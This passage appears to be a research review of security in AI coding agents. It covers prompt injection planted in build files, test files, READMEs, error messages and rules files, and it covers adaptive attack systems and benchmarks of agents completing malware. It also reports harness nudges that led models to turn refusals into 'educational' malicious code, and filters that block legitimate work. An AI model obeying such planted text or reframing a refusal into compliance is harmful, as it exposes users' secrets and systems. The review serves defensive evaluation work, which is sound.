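The user's request affects both steps. *Beyond the Payload*, also from August 2026, introduces CIPR, a benchmark of 20 real projects in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. The attacker's code is planted in a build or test file, and an attack succeeded if that code delivered a secret from the agent's machine to a mock server. The team ran GPT-5.4 in Codex 1,920 times, varying the task, the wording of the request and the extra instructions given to the agent. A second model judged whether the agent had explicitly warned about the planted code, and its verdicts mostly agreed with human annotators' on a sample of 192 runs.

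| Request | Attack succeeded (%) | Agent gave a warning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5 | 9.4 |
| Install and build the project | 24.9 | 34.9 |
| Implement a requested feature | 14.8 | 1.5 |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6 | 1.3 |

Because the planted content is code, the attack can work without the model mistaking it for an instruction. The model only has to run what the user asked it to run, and the same attack would work on a person who ran the tests. An agent can also execute the code without reading it. The published rates for runs without extra instructions imply that the agent never opened the poisoned file in 44 of 159 test runs, and that the attack succeeded in 12 of those 44. For installing and building, it succeeded in 11 of the 22 runs in which the agent had not opened the file.

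When the agent did read the file, the attack succeeded in 51.3% of test runs and 26.4% of installations. The agent gave a warning in 11.3% of test runs and 35.7% of installations. In one project, it noticed a suspicious installation step in the build file and gave a warning before running it. When asked to run the same project's tests, it read a poisoned test helper and kept making fixes and rerunning the tests.

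The researchers conclude that an agent audits files while setting up a project but treats test files as code to run. This is plausible, but the planted code was in the build file when the agent was installing the project and in a test file when it was running tests, so the type of file may explain some of the gap.

All the other requests put the planted code in a test file. Fixing a bug was probably safer because an agent working on a bug runs fewer of the tests. It was not because the agent noticed more, since it almost never gave a warning.

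The wording of the request had a smaller effect, with very terse requests lowering the attack success rate from 25.8% to 20.5%. The paper gives two conflicting explanations, one that the agent explored more and so discovered the poisoned files, the other that it did less. Its worked example, a firmware project, supports the second. The agent made six test runs after the standard request. After the terse one, it made only two and stopped before reaching the planted code.

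Runs with other agents show the same pattern for testing, but their attack success rates (ASR) differ greatly. Without extra instructions, the ASR was 22.6% for GPT-5.4 in Codex, 23.0% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, 7.7% for GPT-5.4 in OpenCode and 6.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Running GPT-5.4 in Codex instead of OpenCode therefore made its ASR about three times as high. The agents with low rates also completed fewer tasks. Codex with GPT-5.4 completed 36.8% of its tasks, OpenCode 20.6% and Claude Code none of 610. Completing no tasks at all suggests a fault in the runs or the scoring, so Claude Code's low ASR is weak evidence that it works safely.

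The README study that Help Net Security reports also fits the idea that an attack works best when it looks like part of the job. Agents set up projects from 500 modified README files, and planted setup steps phrased as direct commands succeeded about 84% of the time. The rate was about 91% when the step was two links away from the README. The step's position within the README made little difference. In the experiments by Day and colleagues, by contrast, the agent only had to describe the project, and a plain order became less effective further down the file.

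### The same text in a live error message

An agent has a stronger reason to act on text that explains why its last command failed. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) studied an attacker who cannot touch the victim's files but controls a service that the victim's agent has to test. The attacker puts the harmful request in the service's error message and presents it as advice on how to recover.

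To test how much placement matters, the team delivered the same text in three ways and told the agent to look at it each time, so the agent was certain to encounter it. Two models ran in mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness, with 45 attempts per cell. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Where the text appeared | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A debugging document in the project | 8.9 | 2.2 |
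| A log about the current failure | 35.6 | 57.8 |
| An error message in response to the agent's own action | 93.3 | 97.8 |

So a low attack success rate for planted documents does not show that a model resists injection in general. Part of the gap may come from how the injected text was written, since recovery advice makes more sense after a failure than in a document.

The attack succeeded less often in the commercial agents, Codex and Claude Code, than in the research harness, mini-swe-agent. The test covered ten harmful actions, each tried 15 times against a small to-do application. With GPT-5.4-mini, the attack succeeded in 84.7% of attempts in mini-swe-agent and 61.3% in Codex. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it succeeded in 98.0% of attempts in mini-swe-agent and 58.7% in Claude Code.

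These averages combine very different actions. Both commercial agents always refused to loosen a file's permissions or add the attacker's login key, but they installed an untrusted package in at least 93% of attempts. One of the ten actions succeeded every time, but it counts as a success if a network address appears in the agent's output, which is much less serious than leaking a key.

Some of the resistance depended on wording. Fu and colleagues rewrote the requests for the three actions that the commercial agents had resisted most, replacing explicit technical terms with general descriptions of a repair. Attack success rates rose from 0–13% to 33–73%. The requested actions were the same in both versions, so the agents had apparently reacted to alarming terms rather than to the actions themselves.

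### Warnings and prevention

*Beyond the Payload* tested whether security rules protect agents by giving some agents ordinary skill files and others the same kind of files plus rules such as not executing unverified code and asking before using the network. Adding the rules raised the share of runs with a warning from 10.1% to 14.8%. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, which is within the range of chance and almost the same as the 22.6% for agents with no extra files.

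The researchers explain that planted code runs as soon as the agent starts the command that contains it, so a warning written afterwards can help the user change a stolen password but cannot stop the theft. A rule against executing unverified code can also conflict with the user's request, because an agent that follows it cannot run the tests when asked.

The results for each request partly support this. In the installation runs, where agents were most likely to inspect the file first, the ASR fell from about 26% to 19% when the rules were added. It fell from about 49% to 43% in test runs and rose from about 10% to 12% for bug fixes. Each figure comes from about 160 runs, so the rules may have had a modest benefit that the study was too small to establish.

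Day and colleagues found a larger effect. They added a rules file that forbade the agent to run scripts or commands found in the project's files, and the ASR fell from 25.7% to 10.2% over 1,000 sessions in each condition. In 17% of sessions, the model's reasoning cited the policy before it declined to run the script. The test favoured the rule because the rule banned exactly the action that the planted text requested, and because the user had only asked for an explanation of the project, which an agent can give without running anything. The team expects that an attacker who adapts the wording will get around the rule. An attacker who can edit the project's files might also change the rules file itself.

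The error-message experiments show a drawback of a strict rule. Fu and colleagues added either a general warning about misleading output or a detailed policy restricting sensitive actions, and they paired each attack with a legitimate request that needed a similar action.

| Text added to the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5: attacks that succeeded | Claude Sonnet 4.5: legitimate requests completed | GPT-5.4-mini: attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.4-mini: legitimate requests completed |
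|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | 94.7 | 100 | 66.0 | 88.7 |
| Detailed policy | 6.0 | 60.7 | 11.3 | 20.7 |

The policy stopped most attacks, but it also stopped GPT-5.4-mini from completing four out of five legitimate requests. A rule based only on actions cannot separate attacks from legitimate requests, because the same file change can belong to either, depending on who asked for it.

Harness developers can track that difference outside the model. *Authority Is Not a String* proposes a harness that mediates tool calls and keeps a separate store of permissions for each session, so that the agent's authority does not come from text in the prompt. A simpler fix works against some attacks. When Nakibly and Babo removed HTML comments before the models read the text, none of the real attacks they had collected succeeded. Removing comments does not protect against visible text or planted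 code.

Whether a warning counts as a defence also depends on the scoring. *CodeIPI*, a small test from the UK's AI Security Institute with 35 injected and 10 harmless samples, counts an agent as having flagged an injection only if it also resisted it, so an agent that ran the planted code and then warned the user would get no credit. *Beyond the Payload* scores the warning separately. This is more informative for a user who can still limit the damage, but it can make an agent look more protected than it is.

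### Rules files that argue against security checks

An attacker could also use a rules file to make the agent write insecure code. A monitor would have no suspicious command to catch, and the code could still pass its functional tests. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) tested this in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* on 36 tasks from SecRepoBench, in which the agent fills in missing code in a C or C++ project.

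For each of 12 weakness classes, the researchers wrote two rules files, one moderate and one insistent, that described defensive checks as bad engineering without naming a weakness or using the word "security". They tested the files on Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code, and on Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode. They checked the resulting code with the benchmark's functional tests and with an input that triggers a crash through the original flaw.

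The share of secure solutions with a rules file differed from the share on the same tasks without one by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were improvements. In 204 pairs of solutions to the same task, one written with the file and one without, only one solution was secure in 30 pairs. It was the one written without the file in 15 of those, which is what random variation between runs would produce.

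The study is too small to show that such files are harmless. Each agent attempted each of the 36 tasks once per condition, so a change of fewer than six tasks, or about 17 percentage points, could be due to chance. Insecure example code had a much clearer effect in the ETH Zurich experiments, but those tasks always included similar code to copy, so the two results do not show that examples influence agents more than written advice does.

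The agents also differed in what they told the developer. Claude Code named the rules file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it said it had left out extra checks because of an instruction in the file, and warned that malformed input could crash the program. A reviewer could act on such a message. The two models in OpenCode mentioned the file mostly in their reasoning, which a developer may never read.

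Recognising the attack did not reliably help. In 18 sessions, a model's reasoning described the file as an attack, but only four of the final messages mentioned it. Compared with the run without a file, the code went from secure to vulnerable in three of those 18 sessions and from vulnerable to secure in two. In one session, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided to disregard the file as adversarial and still wrote vulnerable code, though it may have made the same mistake without the file.

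### Newer models and persistent attackers

Some of the newest attack success rates are much lower. In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo replayed 43 real attacks against five models acting as the targeted agents. They had found the attacks hidden in GitHub issues and pull requests. One small, fast model carried out 19% of the attacks, and the other four carried out none. The attacks came from ordinary GitHub users, many of whom may have made little effort, and the researchers ran the test offline, without the projects' live systems.

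Developers' own tests are also encouraging. In its June 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5, and by extension Claude Fable 5, as broadly comparable to earlier models in resisting malicious attacks. It also reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card gives a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8.

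The setting can change such figures substantially. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model used a graphical interface without safeguards. A low success rate per attempt also offers less protection when an attacker can try again.

An attacker who learns from failed attempts succeeds far more often than one who tries once. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that hides harmful code in a project, tests it against the target agent and revises it after each failure. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the DeepSeek harness, a single attempt at a random location sent out data in 2.9% of projects and destroyed files in none. The full system raised these rates to 76.5% and 44.1%. Averaged over four goals, including planting a backdoor, it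 succeeded in 65% of projects against Claude Code and 75% against the DeepSeek harness. It needed about five to eight trials per project, depending on the goal.

The team kept 384 successful cases as a benchmark called TrojanBench and replayed them against other agents. Because every case had already succeeded against at least one agent, the results measure how well attacks transfer and don't estimate how often attacks in ordinary poisoned projects succeed. Data-theft attacks developed against Claude Code succeeded on average 78.6% of the time against the other three harnesses, while attacks developed against those three succeeded 32.3% of the time against Claude Code. Testing only against the weaker harnesses would therefore have understated what a determined attacker could do to all of them.

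## Requests to complete malicious programs

A malicious user can openly ask an agent to write spyware or complete a half-written virus, without hiding anything in the project. The attempt fails if the model refuses, the provider's filters block the request, or the agent is unable to write the program. Older tests mostly looked for refusals and harmful text. An agent that saves and runs files can produce a finished program, so its ability to write one also matters.

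RedCode, a 2024 benchmark, tested whether agents would run risky code and whether they would write harmful programs, and its scoring included executing code. JAWS-Bench, which Saha and colleagues released in October 2025, also varies the files the agent starts with.

### Three workspaces

In the first setting, the workspace is empty and the agent receives one of 182 written requests. The requests come from RMCBench, an earlier collection for testing language models, and cover 11 kinds of malicious program in nine programming languages. The published rates imply that 80 requests name the attack and 102 describe what the program should do without words that reveal the attack.

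The second setting has 100 tasks, also from RMCBench. Each workspace contains one malicious file in which a placeholder marks a missing passage, and the agent has to fill it in.

The third setting has 180 tasks, each a project of several files. To make them, the team gave the requests from the first setting to an uncensored 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, which wrote 182 projects. Two failed checks by a static analyser, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal and manual review. In each remaining project, the team took the file with the most functions and replaced the body of one function with a placeholder.

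The empty and multi-file settings therefore share the same malicious purposes and differ in little besides the starting files. The single files come from a different source, so differences in results between them and the other two settings may have other causes.

The main experiments used seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, in the OpenHands harness. Each model had one attempt per task, with up to 100 steps, no human present and restricted network access.

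### Four cumulative measures

Suppose an agent receives N requests. It complies with C of them. In H of those cases, the result is harmful. In P of the harmful cases, all the files parse, meaning that they contain no syntax errors. In R of the cases that parse, the program also runs to the end without an error. The four measures all divide by N:

- compliance rate = C/N
- attack success rate (ASR) = H/N
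- syntax-error-free rate = P/N
- runtime-error-free rate = R/N

For GPT-4.1 on the 180 multi-file projects, C was 174 (96.7%), H was 163 (90.6%), P was 144 (80.0%) and R was 79 (43.9%). A program that runs but isn't harmful doesn't count toward P or R.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the first two decisions, and its judgments closely matched the team's on a small sample. Parsing software made the third. For the fourth, a separate agent that could not edit the files worked out how to start the program and ran it in a container, an isolated environment on the test machine.

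The judge counts an empty workspace or an unfilled placeholder as a refusal, so an agent that tries to help and fails can look cautious. In the two settings where the workspace already contains code, the judge counts any completion as harmful, even if the added lines are innocent by themselves, because they complete a malicious program. The ASR in those settings therefore mostly measures whether the agent filled in the missing code.

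### What the agents wrote

The published average for the empty workspace includes a seventh model, Llama 3 8B, which is missing from the other two averages. The table therefore also gives the average over the same six models in all three settings. All figures are percentages.

| Workspace | Complied | Harmful | Harmful and parses | Harmful and runs to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, as published (seven models) | 60.5 | 57.8 | 52.3 | 27.2 |
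| Empty, six models | 56.2 | 54.3 | 49.6 | 28.1 |
| One unfinished file, six models | 77.7 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 4.3 |
| Several files, six models | 84.0 | 74.1 | 59.9 | 31.3 |

The paper's abstract gives the main figures in the last row as about 75% and 32%, which is slightly higher than the results support. The empty-workspace figures also don't follow the formulas, because they are unweighted averages of the rates for open and disguised requests. Calculating the rate over all 182 requests would raise GPT-4.1's ASR from 32.0% to 34.1%.

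On average, models produce harmful output more often as the workspace fills up, but individual models can show the opposite trend. GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's o1 had refused most often, but existing code made them much less resistant. GPT-4.1's ASR rose from 32.0% with an empty workspace to 90.6% with a multi-file project, and o1's rose from 22.6% to 60.6%. DeepSeek-R1's ASR was already 78.0% in the empty workspace and rose only to 88.3%. Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 70.2% to 45.0%, which Saha and colleagues attribute to trouble with placeholders and with fitting new code into a project.

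They explain the increase by arguing that a gap in an existing file looks like routine code completion. The change in the judge's rules probably also contributed. In an empty workspace, the judge could accept a response as harmless if the agent wrote only the innocent part of the request, but in the other settings a small, innocent function was enough to count as a successful attack.

### Why the single files so rarely run

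The agents complied with 77.7% of the single-file tasks, but only 4.3% of the tasks ended in harmful code that ran. Most of the drop came from code that didn't parse. About 37% of the harmful results parsed, compared with 81% for the multi-file projects and 91% for the empty workspace. Of the results that parsed, one in six ran to the end, compared with about half in the other two settings.

The agents often had trouble making the edit. In roughly half of the single-file runs, the editing tool reported at least once that it had replaced nothing, usually because the agent had not matched the text around the placeholder. In about 11% of runs, the agent never recovered and either gave up or edited the file incorrectly. These failures don't reflect caution, since the agent had already agreed to help.

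Failed edits cannot explain the whole dip, because runs that left the placeholder untouched counted as refusals and were excluded before the parsing stage. Saha and colleagues also mention partial edits that left the code inconsistent, references to packages the program could not load, and files with no entry point. A file cut out of a larger program may fail even if the agent completes it well. The multi-file projects were less prone to this problem because the team had told the model that generated them to include build files and a clear entry point.

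The dip is therefore poor evidence that coding agents would struggle to complete partly written malware. Most agents in Wu and colleagues' newer benchmark usually produced working code, even when they had to rewrite whole files. Such an agent would probably fail less often at replacing a placeholder, if it agreed to try.

### A program that runs has not necessarily done harm

The last measure requires a program to finish and return an exit code that signals no error. It does not check what the program did, so spyware that finds nothing to record can pass, as can a program that catches every error and exits. The measure can also miss working malware. A program designed to run until someone stops it may never finish, and one that needs the internet may fail because the container restricts access.

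In an example from Saha and colleagues, GPT-4.1 first refused to write an attack program, then offered what it called an educational simulation in a controlled environment. The paper labels this a successful jailbreak (getting a model past its safety training). A simulation of that kind could pass all four stages without being able to attack anything.

The rates for different kinds of malware have the same weakness. Of the attempts at rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence in an operating system, 64.1% produced harmful code, but only 26.5% produced code that ran. For adware, the figures were 61.1% and 55.6%. Rootkits usually need a particular system and high privileges, so part of their larger drop may be due to the container rather than the quality of the code.

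A stricter test would check whether the attack did damage, as *CIBER* (Ba, Li and Li, 2026) does for agents that write and run code in a chat session. After each attack, its scoring system inspects the container for real effects, such as a file sent out of it, and classifies the result as safe, an attempt or a success. This also catches an agent that refuses in words after its code has already acted. *CIBER* mainly tests injected instructions and poisoned memory, so its success rates are weak evidence of how agents respond to malicious users, but its scoring could be applied to JAWS-Bench.

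### Refusals inside an agent

To find out whether the harness matters, the team also sent the openly malicious requests directly to the seven models. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Model alone | In OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1 | 15.0 |
| o1 | 10.0 | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.4 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.3 | 26.3 |
| Mistral Large | 32.4 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.8 | 60.0 |
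| Llama 3 8B | 35.0 | 72.5 |

Saha and colleagues report that the ASR was on average 1.6 times as high in the agent as for the models alone, in line with RedCode's earlier finding that models resist less inside an agent. The 1.6 is the average of the seven models' ratios, whereas the average ASR rose from 31.4% to 44.8%, a factor of 1.4. Three of the rates for models alone are impossible with 80 attempts, so the two sets of rates may not cover exactly the same requests.

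The agents' logs suggest that the harness raised the rate by keeping models working after they refused. OpenHands was running unattended, and it answered each refusal with a standard message telling the model to continue with whatever approach it thought suitable and not to ask a human for help. The model then made a plan, often recast the job as educational or demonstration code, and expanded the code over the following steps.

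Some of the effect therefore comes from that message. In Codex, a first refusal would probably end the loop and stand unless the user objected. A malicious user can object by typing "continue", which takes no skill.

GPT-4.1 was the only model whose ASR was lower in the agent than without a harness, apparently because it often asked clarifying questions that nobody was there to answer, and so never changed the files. It does not seem to have been more cautious, since in the logs it complied in about 35% of cases, roughly its ASR without a harness.

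The effect of wording also depended on the harness. GPT-4.1's ASR rose from 15.0% with open requests to 49.0% with disguised ones in OpenHands, but only from 28.8% to 33.3% in SWE-agent. The Codex test used a different model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, so its result cannot separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

Across the seven models in OpenHands, the average ASR was 44.8% for open requests and 70.7% for disguised ones. (The paper gives o1's rate for disguised requests as both 64.7% and 26.5%. Its overall results match the lower figure.) Saha and colleagues conclude that the models react to alarming words, which Fu and colleagues also found when they reworded planted error messages. But a disguised request can also be ambiguous, since a program that floods a server with connections resembles a tool for testing how much traffic the server can take. The judge's instructions described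 the requested function as malicious, so an agent got no credit for a reasonable innocent reading.

### An instruction to check first

The team then tried a defence that needs no new training. They added an instruction to the system prompt, the standing text that the harness gives the model. The agent had to check the request for possible harm before starting work, then inspect the workspace and decide whether completing the task would produce something harmful. If either check found a risk, the agent was to refuse and explain why.

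They tested this on the multi-file projects with one model from each of five families. Compliance fell by 19 to 43 points for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 70B, and hardly changed for Qwen3-235B. Mistral Large had the largest fall, but it still complied with about a third of the requests.

Every task in that test was malicious, so the result does not show how often the instruction would make the agent refuse honest users. Security staff routinely ask for code that looks dangerous, and an agent told to refuse anything risky may refuse them. The defence also depends on the attacker being unable to change the system prompt. Attackers cannot change it when the agent runs on a company's servers, but they can when they run an open-source harness on their own computer.

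### What current agents refuse

For newer models, the most specific figures come from developers testing their own products. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) reports a test of malicious use in Claude Code. The test uses 61 prompts that break Anthropic's rules, such as requests for malware or secret monitoring software, and 61 that are sensitive but allowed, such as requests to test a website for vulnerabilities. Each model received each prompt ten times, with the usual Claude Code tools and system prompt but without the extra filters that Anthropic uses in production.

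| Model | Permitted requests completed (%) | Malicious requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 99.7 | 83.6 |
| Mythos 5 | 99.0 | 90.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.4 | 90.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 90.7 |

Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse in about 59 of 610 malicious runs, and Opus 5 in about 100. Opus 5 was also the most helpful with permitted requests, and Sonnet 5 the least, which suggests a slight tradeoff between refusing malicious requests and helping with permitted ones.

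Very different patterns of behavior can produce nearly the same average refusal rate over repeated prompts. If Mythos 5.1 had the same 9.7% chance of complying with each prompt, a user who sent a prompt ten times would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. If it always complied with six prompts and always refused the other 55, repeating a prompt would not help the user.

Refusal of malicious requests has not risen steadily from one release to the next. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused such requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that, of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with permitted security tasks at the highest rate and refused malicious ones at the lowest rate.

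These refusal rates do not show that current agents are safer than those in JAWS-Bench, because both the requests and the scoring differ. Anthropic describes its test as a set of prompts and does not mention half-finished malicious projects, the setting in which GPT-4.1's resistance fell sharply. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) found similar problems with comparing results across 13 public sets of malicious coding prompts, including RedCode and JAWS-Bench. The sets range from 100 to 12,662 prompts and classify malware in different ways. None reports Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far several raters agree beyond chance, for its refusal labels.

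Some prompt sets also mix requests for working programs with requests for explanations. In *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026), five models sorted 6,675 prompts from eight sets and classed 4,748 as requests for code and 1,923 as requests for knowledge. The distinction can change results considerably. In an unpublished test that Young and Moody cite, 13 coding models refused nearly all the requests for knowledge but complied more often when the matching request was for code. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models.

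### Filters around the model

Some commercial products have other safeguards besides the model's own refusals. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos to vetted people and organisations. Fable is open to everyone, but separate classifiers screen requests for high-risk security work. When they block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The 90.3% in the table is for the model without these classifiers, whereas a Fable user would encounter both the classifiers and the model's own refusals.

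The filters also stop legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's classifiers would block some harmless or borderline requests, and chose a wider safety margin because the model had become better at hacking. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing in November, which included Claude Code. Anthropic considers the new safeguards equally robust, but the drop in blocks cannot confirm that because it could result from fewer false positives or more missed attacks.

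Neither layer stops someone who downloads an open model and removes its safety training. Such a person does not need a large model, since Saha and colleagues used a fairly small uncensored one to write the 180 malicious projects that they then asked the commercial models to complete.

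## How a test decides that code is exploitable

Saha and colleagues asked a language model whether each program was harmful, whereas Wu and colleagues attacked each program and recorded the results. Both methods are security oracles, and the choice of oracle can change a published rate by more than 20 percentage points for the same code. Researchers use four main types of oracle.

| Oracle | What goes in | What it observes | Typical errors |
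|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Source code and a set of rules | Whether the code matches a pattern that a rule describes | Misses flaws that no rule covers, and flags safe code that resembles a flaw |
| Replayed exploit | A running program and an attack | Whether the attack has its intended effect, such as a crash or a stolen file | Misses flaws that this attack does not reach |
| Security regression test | A program and the tests that came with a fix | Whether the program passes the checks written for the fixed version | Accepts code that only looks like the fix, or rejects a safe alternative |
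| Human or model judge | Source code, often with a list of criteria | What the judge concludes from reading | Trusts plausible code, and may change its verdict with the wording of the question |

### Warnings from static analysis

The simplest static analysis rules look for risky functions. More elaborate ones trace outside input through the program and warn if it reaches a sensitive operation, such as a database query, without passing a check that the rule recognises. According to *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), static analysis is popular because it takes few resources to run, gives the same answer every time and covers code that no test runs.

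Many studies of generated code still depend on static analysis. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) reviewed nine studies from leading software-engineering venues in 2025, eight of which used static analysers to evaluate the code. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) compared ways of making models write safer code and scored security using only CodeQL, a static analyser.

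Firouzi and Ghafari also compared the tools' results with human judgment. Reviewers read all 1,080 programs that GPT-4o had written for 108 tasks, checking each program for the one type of weakness its task targeted. The reviewers judged 61% of the programs secure, compared with 60% for Semgrep and 80% for CodeQL.

Semgrep flagged about as many programs as the reviewers did, but only 65% of its individual verdicts matched theirs. Its published error rates imply that it missed about 190 vulnerable programs and flagged about 210 secure ones, so the errors nearly cancelled out in the total. CodeQL caught only 34% of the vulnerable programs, and 61% of its verdicts matched the reviewers', the same share as if it had called every program secure. (CodeQL's published error rates imply about 68%, so the paper's figures are not fully consistent.) Warnings that both tools gave were more reliable than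 either tool's warnings alone, but they covered just 30% of the vulnerable programs.

How much an analyser catches also depends on where the programs came from. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), analysers flagged about 5% of the insecure programs in one benchmark and 80% to 94% in another, whose builders had used analyser warnings to create it. When the study gave models the warnings as advice, the models often removed behaviour that broke a rule but that the task required. A benchmark that scores security with the same rules would count this as an improvement.

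Detection also depends on the type of flaw. Steinberg and Gal ran Semgrep on the combined code changes from each of MOSAIC-Bench's 199 ticket sequences, all of which end in an exploitable application. Semgrep gave at least one security warning for 87 sequences. These included 24 of the 35 in which outside data reaches a dangerous operation, but only 21 of the 59 in which the application's logic is at fault, for example because users can give themselves extra rights. Any security warning counted, even one about something else, so the real detection rate may be lower.

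Attacking code that an analyser has passed can also reveal what it missed. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) collected 1,355 Python programs from three security datasets and kept the 654 that neither Bandit nor Semgrep flagged. GPT-5.4-nano suggested possible weaknesses in 235 of these, then wrote and ran exploits. It found evidence of a working attack in 95 programs, or 14.5% of the 654. The weaknesses that both tools missed included predictable random numbers and weak password hashing.

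Many programs in these datasets are insecure by design, so 14.5% is not an estimate for ordinary code that passes a scan. It may be too low for this collection, because nobody attacked the 419 programs in which the model had flagged no weaknesses. It may also be too high, because it includes partly confirmed attacks, and the same model suggested the weaknesses and judged whether its exploits had worked.

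### What a successful exploit proves

An exploit oracle needs a program that runs. In MOSAIC-Bench, the test system installs the agent's code in a fresh container, waits until the application responds, sends the attack and checks for its effect, such as a file the attacker should not be able to read. The exploits in CASE-Bench, by Yu and colleagues, work similarly. For memory flaws, the effect is usually a report from a sanitiser, a tool that detects illegal memory access in a running program. For web applications, it is an action the attacker has no right to perform. The researchers defined the effect for each exploit in advance. If a technical fault prevents the exploit from finishing, the system runs it again and does not count the code as secure.

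A successful attack proves that the program has a flaw, however careful the code looks, but a failed one proves only that this attack didn't work on this program. *PoCo* (2025), which generates exploits for blockchain programs, explains the difference: an exploit needs a single open path, while a correct fix has to close all of them.

An archive importer might reject any entry name that contains the notation for "go up one folder". An exploit that uses this notation will fail, so the test will report the code as secure. But the importer may still accept an entry whose name is a complete path from the top of the disk, which would let an attacker write the file wherever they want.

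Yu and colleagues measured how often a program that resists one exploit is wrongly cleared as safe. For 40 of their 145 tasks, they wrote three variations of the original exploit, for instance with the harmful input encoded differently. Of the programs that had resisted the original, 7.3% were vulnerable to at least one variation. The true share of wrongly cleared programs could be higher, because they tried only three variations per task.

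Research on repairing known vulnerabilities has the same problem, because it often tests a repair with the original exploit. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a repair can block the place where the program crashed and leave the underlying defect reachable by another route. *P2Patch* (2026) keeps searching for new ways around each repair instead of replaying one exploit. A repair survives if the search finds no further attack, but *P2Patch* does not claim that the repair is complete. Some of its attacks also worked against the developers' official fixes.

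A test can also mislead depending on which effect it checks for. Many repair tests check that the program no longer crashes and that its usual tests still pass. *PatchBench* (2026) also checks whether the program still behaves correctly on harmless input. Without that check, the average share of tasks that agents appeared to solve rose by 8.1 percentage points. The researchers read all 18 Codex repairs that failed only this check and found that none had fixed the vulnerability.

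A successful exploit can also show less than its label suggests. For example, some MOSAIC-Bench sequences count as exploitable once the application has saved the attacker's data. Patir and colleagues describe a static label as a property of the checker and a passed exploit test as a property of the code. This slightly overstates what exploit tests show, because the result also depends on the chosen attack and the effect the test checks for.

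### Two oracles on the same 28,984 programs

Yu and colleagues compared static analysis with exploits on all 28,984 working programs from their main experiment. To give static analysis a good chance, they used the analysers CodeQL and Joern with rules for the weakness relevant to each task, and counted only warnings that involved the newly written code.

| | Exploit failed | Exploit succeeded |
|---|---|---|
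| No warning from static analysis | 5,138 | 8,778 |
| Warning from static analysis | 1,901 | 13,167 |

The oracles gave different results for 36.8% of the programs. If the exploit's result is treated as correct, 87% of the programs that static analysis flagged were exploitable (precision 0.87), and it flagged 60% of the exploitable programs (recall 0.60). It missed some programs that look protected because they have a bounds check, but the check is off by one.

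The effect on a published rate is easier to see with round numbers. Suppose a model writes 1,000 working programs, of which 750 are exploitable:

- With a recall of 0.60, static analysis flags 450 of the 750 and misses 300.
- With a precision of 0.87, those 450 make up 87% of all the flagged programs, so there are about 517 flagged programs in total. The other 67 resisted the exploit.
- A study that relied on static analysis would report that 51.7% of the working programs are vulnerable, when the exploit shows 75%.

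Static analysis can also overstate the share of exploitable code. In the example, it flags 60% of the exploitable programs and about 27% of the others (67 of 250). Suppose a better model writes another 1,000 programs, only 300 of them are exploitable, and the analyser's two error rates stay the same. It flags 180 of the 300 and about 188 of the other 700, so the reported share is 36.8%, although the true share is 30%. The true share has fallen by 45 points, but the reported share has fallen by only about 15.

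Precision also falls in the safer batch, where only 180 of the 368 flagged programs are exploitable, a precision of 0.49 from the same tool with the same rules. Precision measured on mostly vulnerable code is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a tool will give on better code. At these error rates, the misses and false alarms cancel when about 40% of the programs are exploitable. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers found 39% of their programs vulnerable, and Semgrep, with similar error rates, flagged almost exactly that many.

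The exploit's errors are smaller in this example. If varied exploits broke 7.3% of the 250 programs that had resisted, the exploitable total would rise from 750 to about 768. Static analysis would have been right about any of those 18 extra programs that were among the 67 it had flagged, but even if all 18 were, its precision would rise only to about 0.91.

Testing the analyser only on the original projects, where the status of the code was known, would have overstated its accuracy. There, its rules missed 17% of the vulnerable versions and flagged 13% of the fixed ones. On code that models wrote, they missed 40% of the exploitable programs and flagged 27% of the others. This is probably because the rules match flaws and fixes as human developers wrote them, while models produce many half-correct versions in between.

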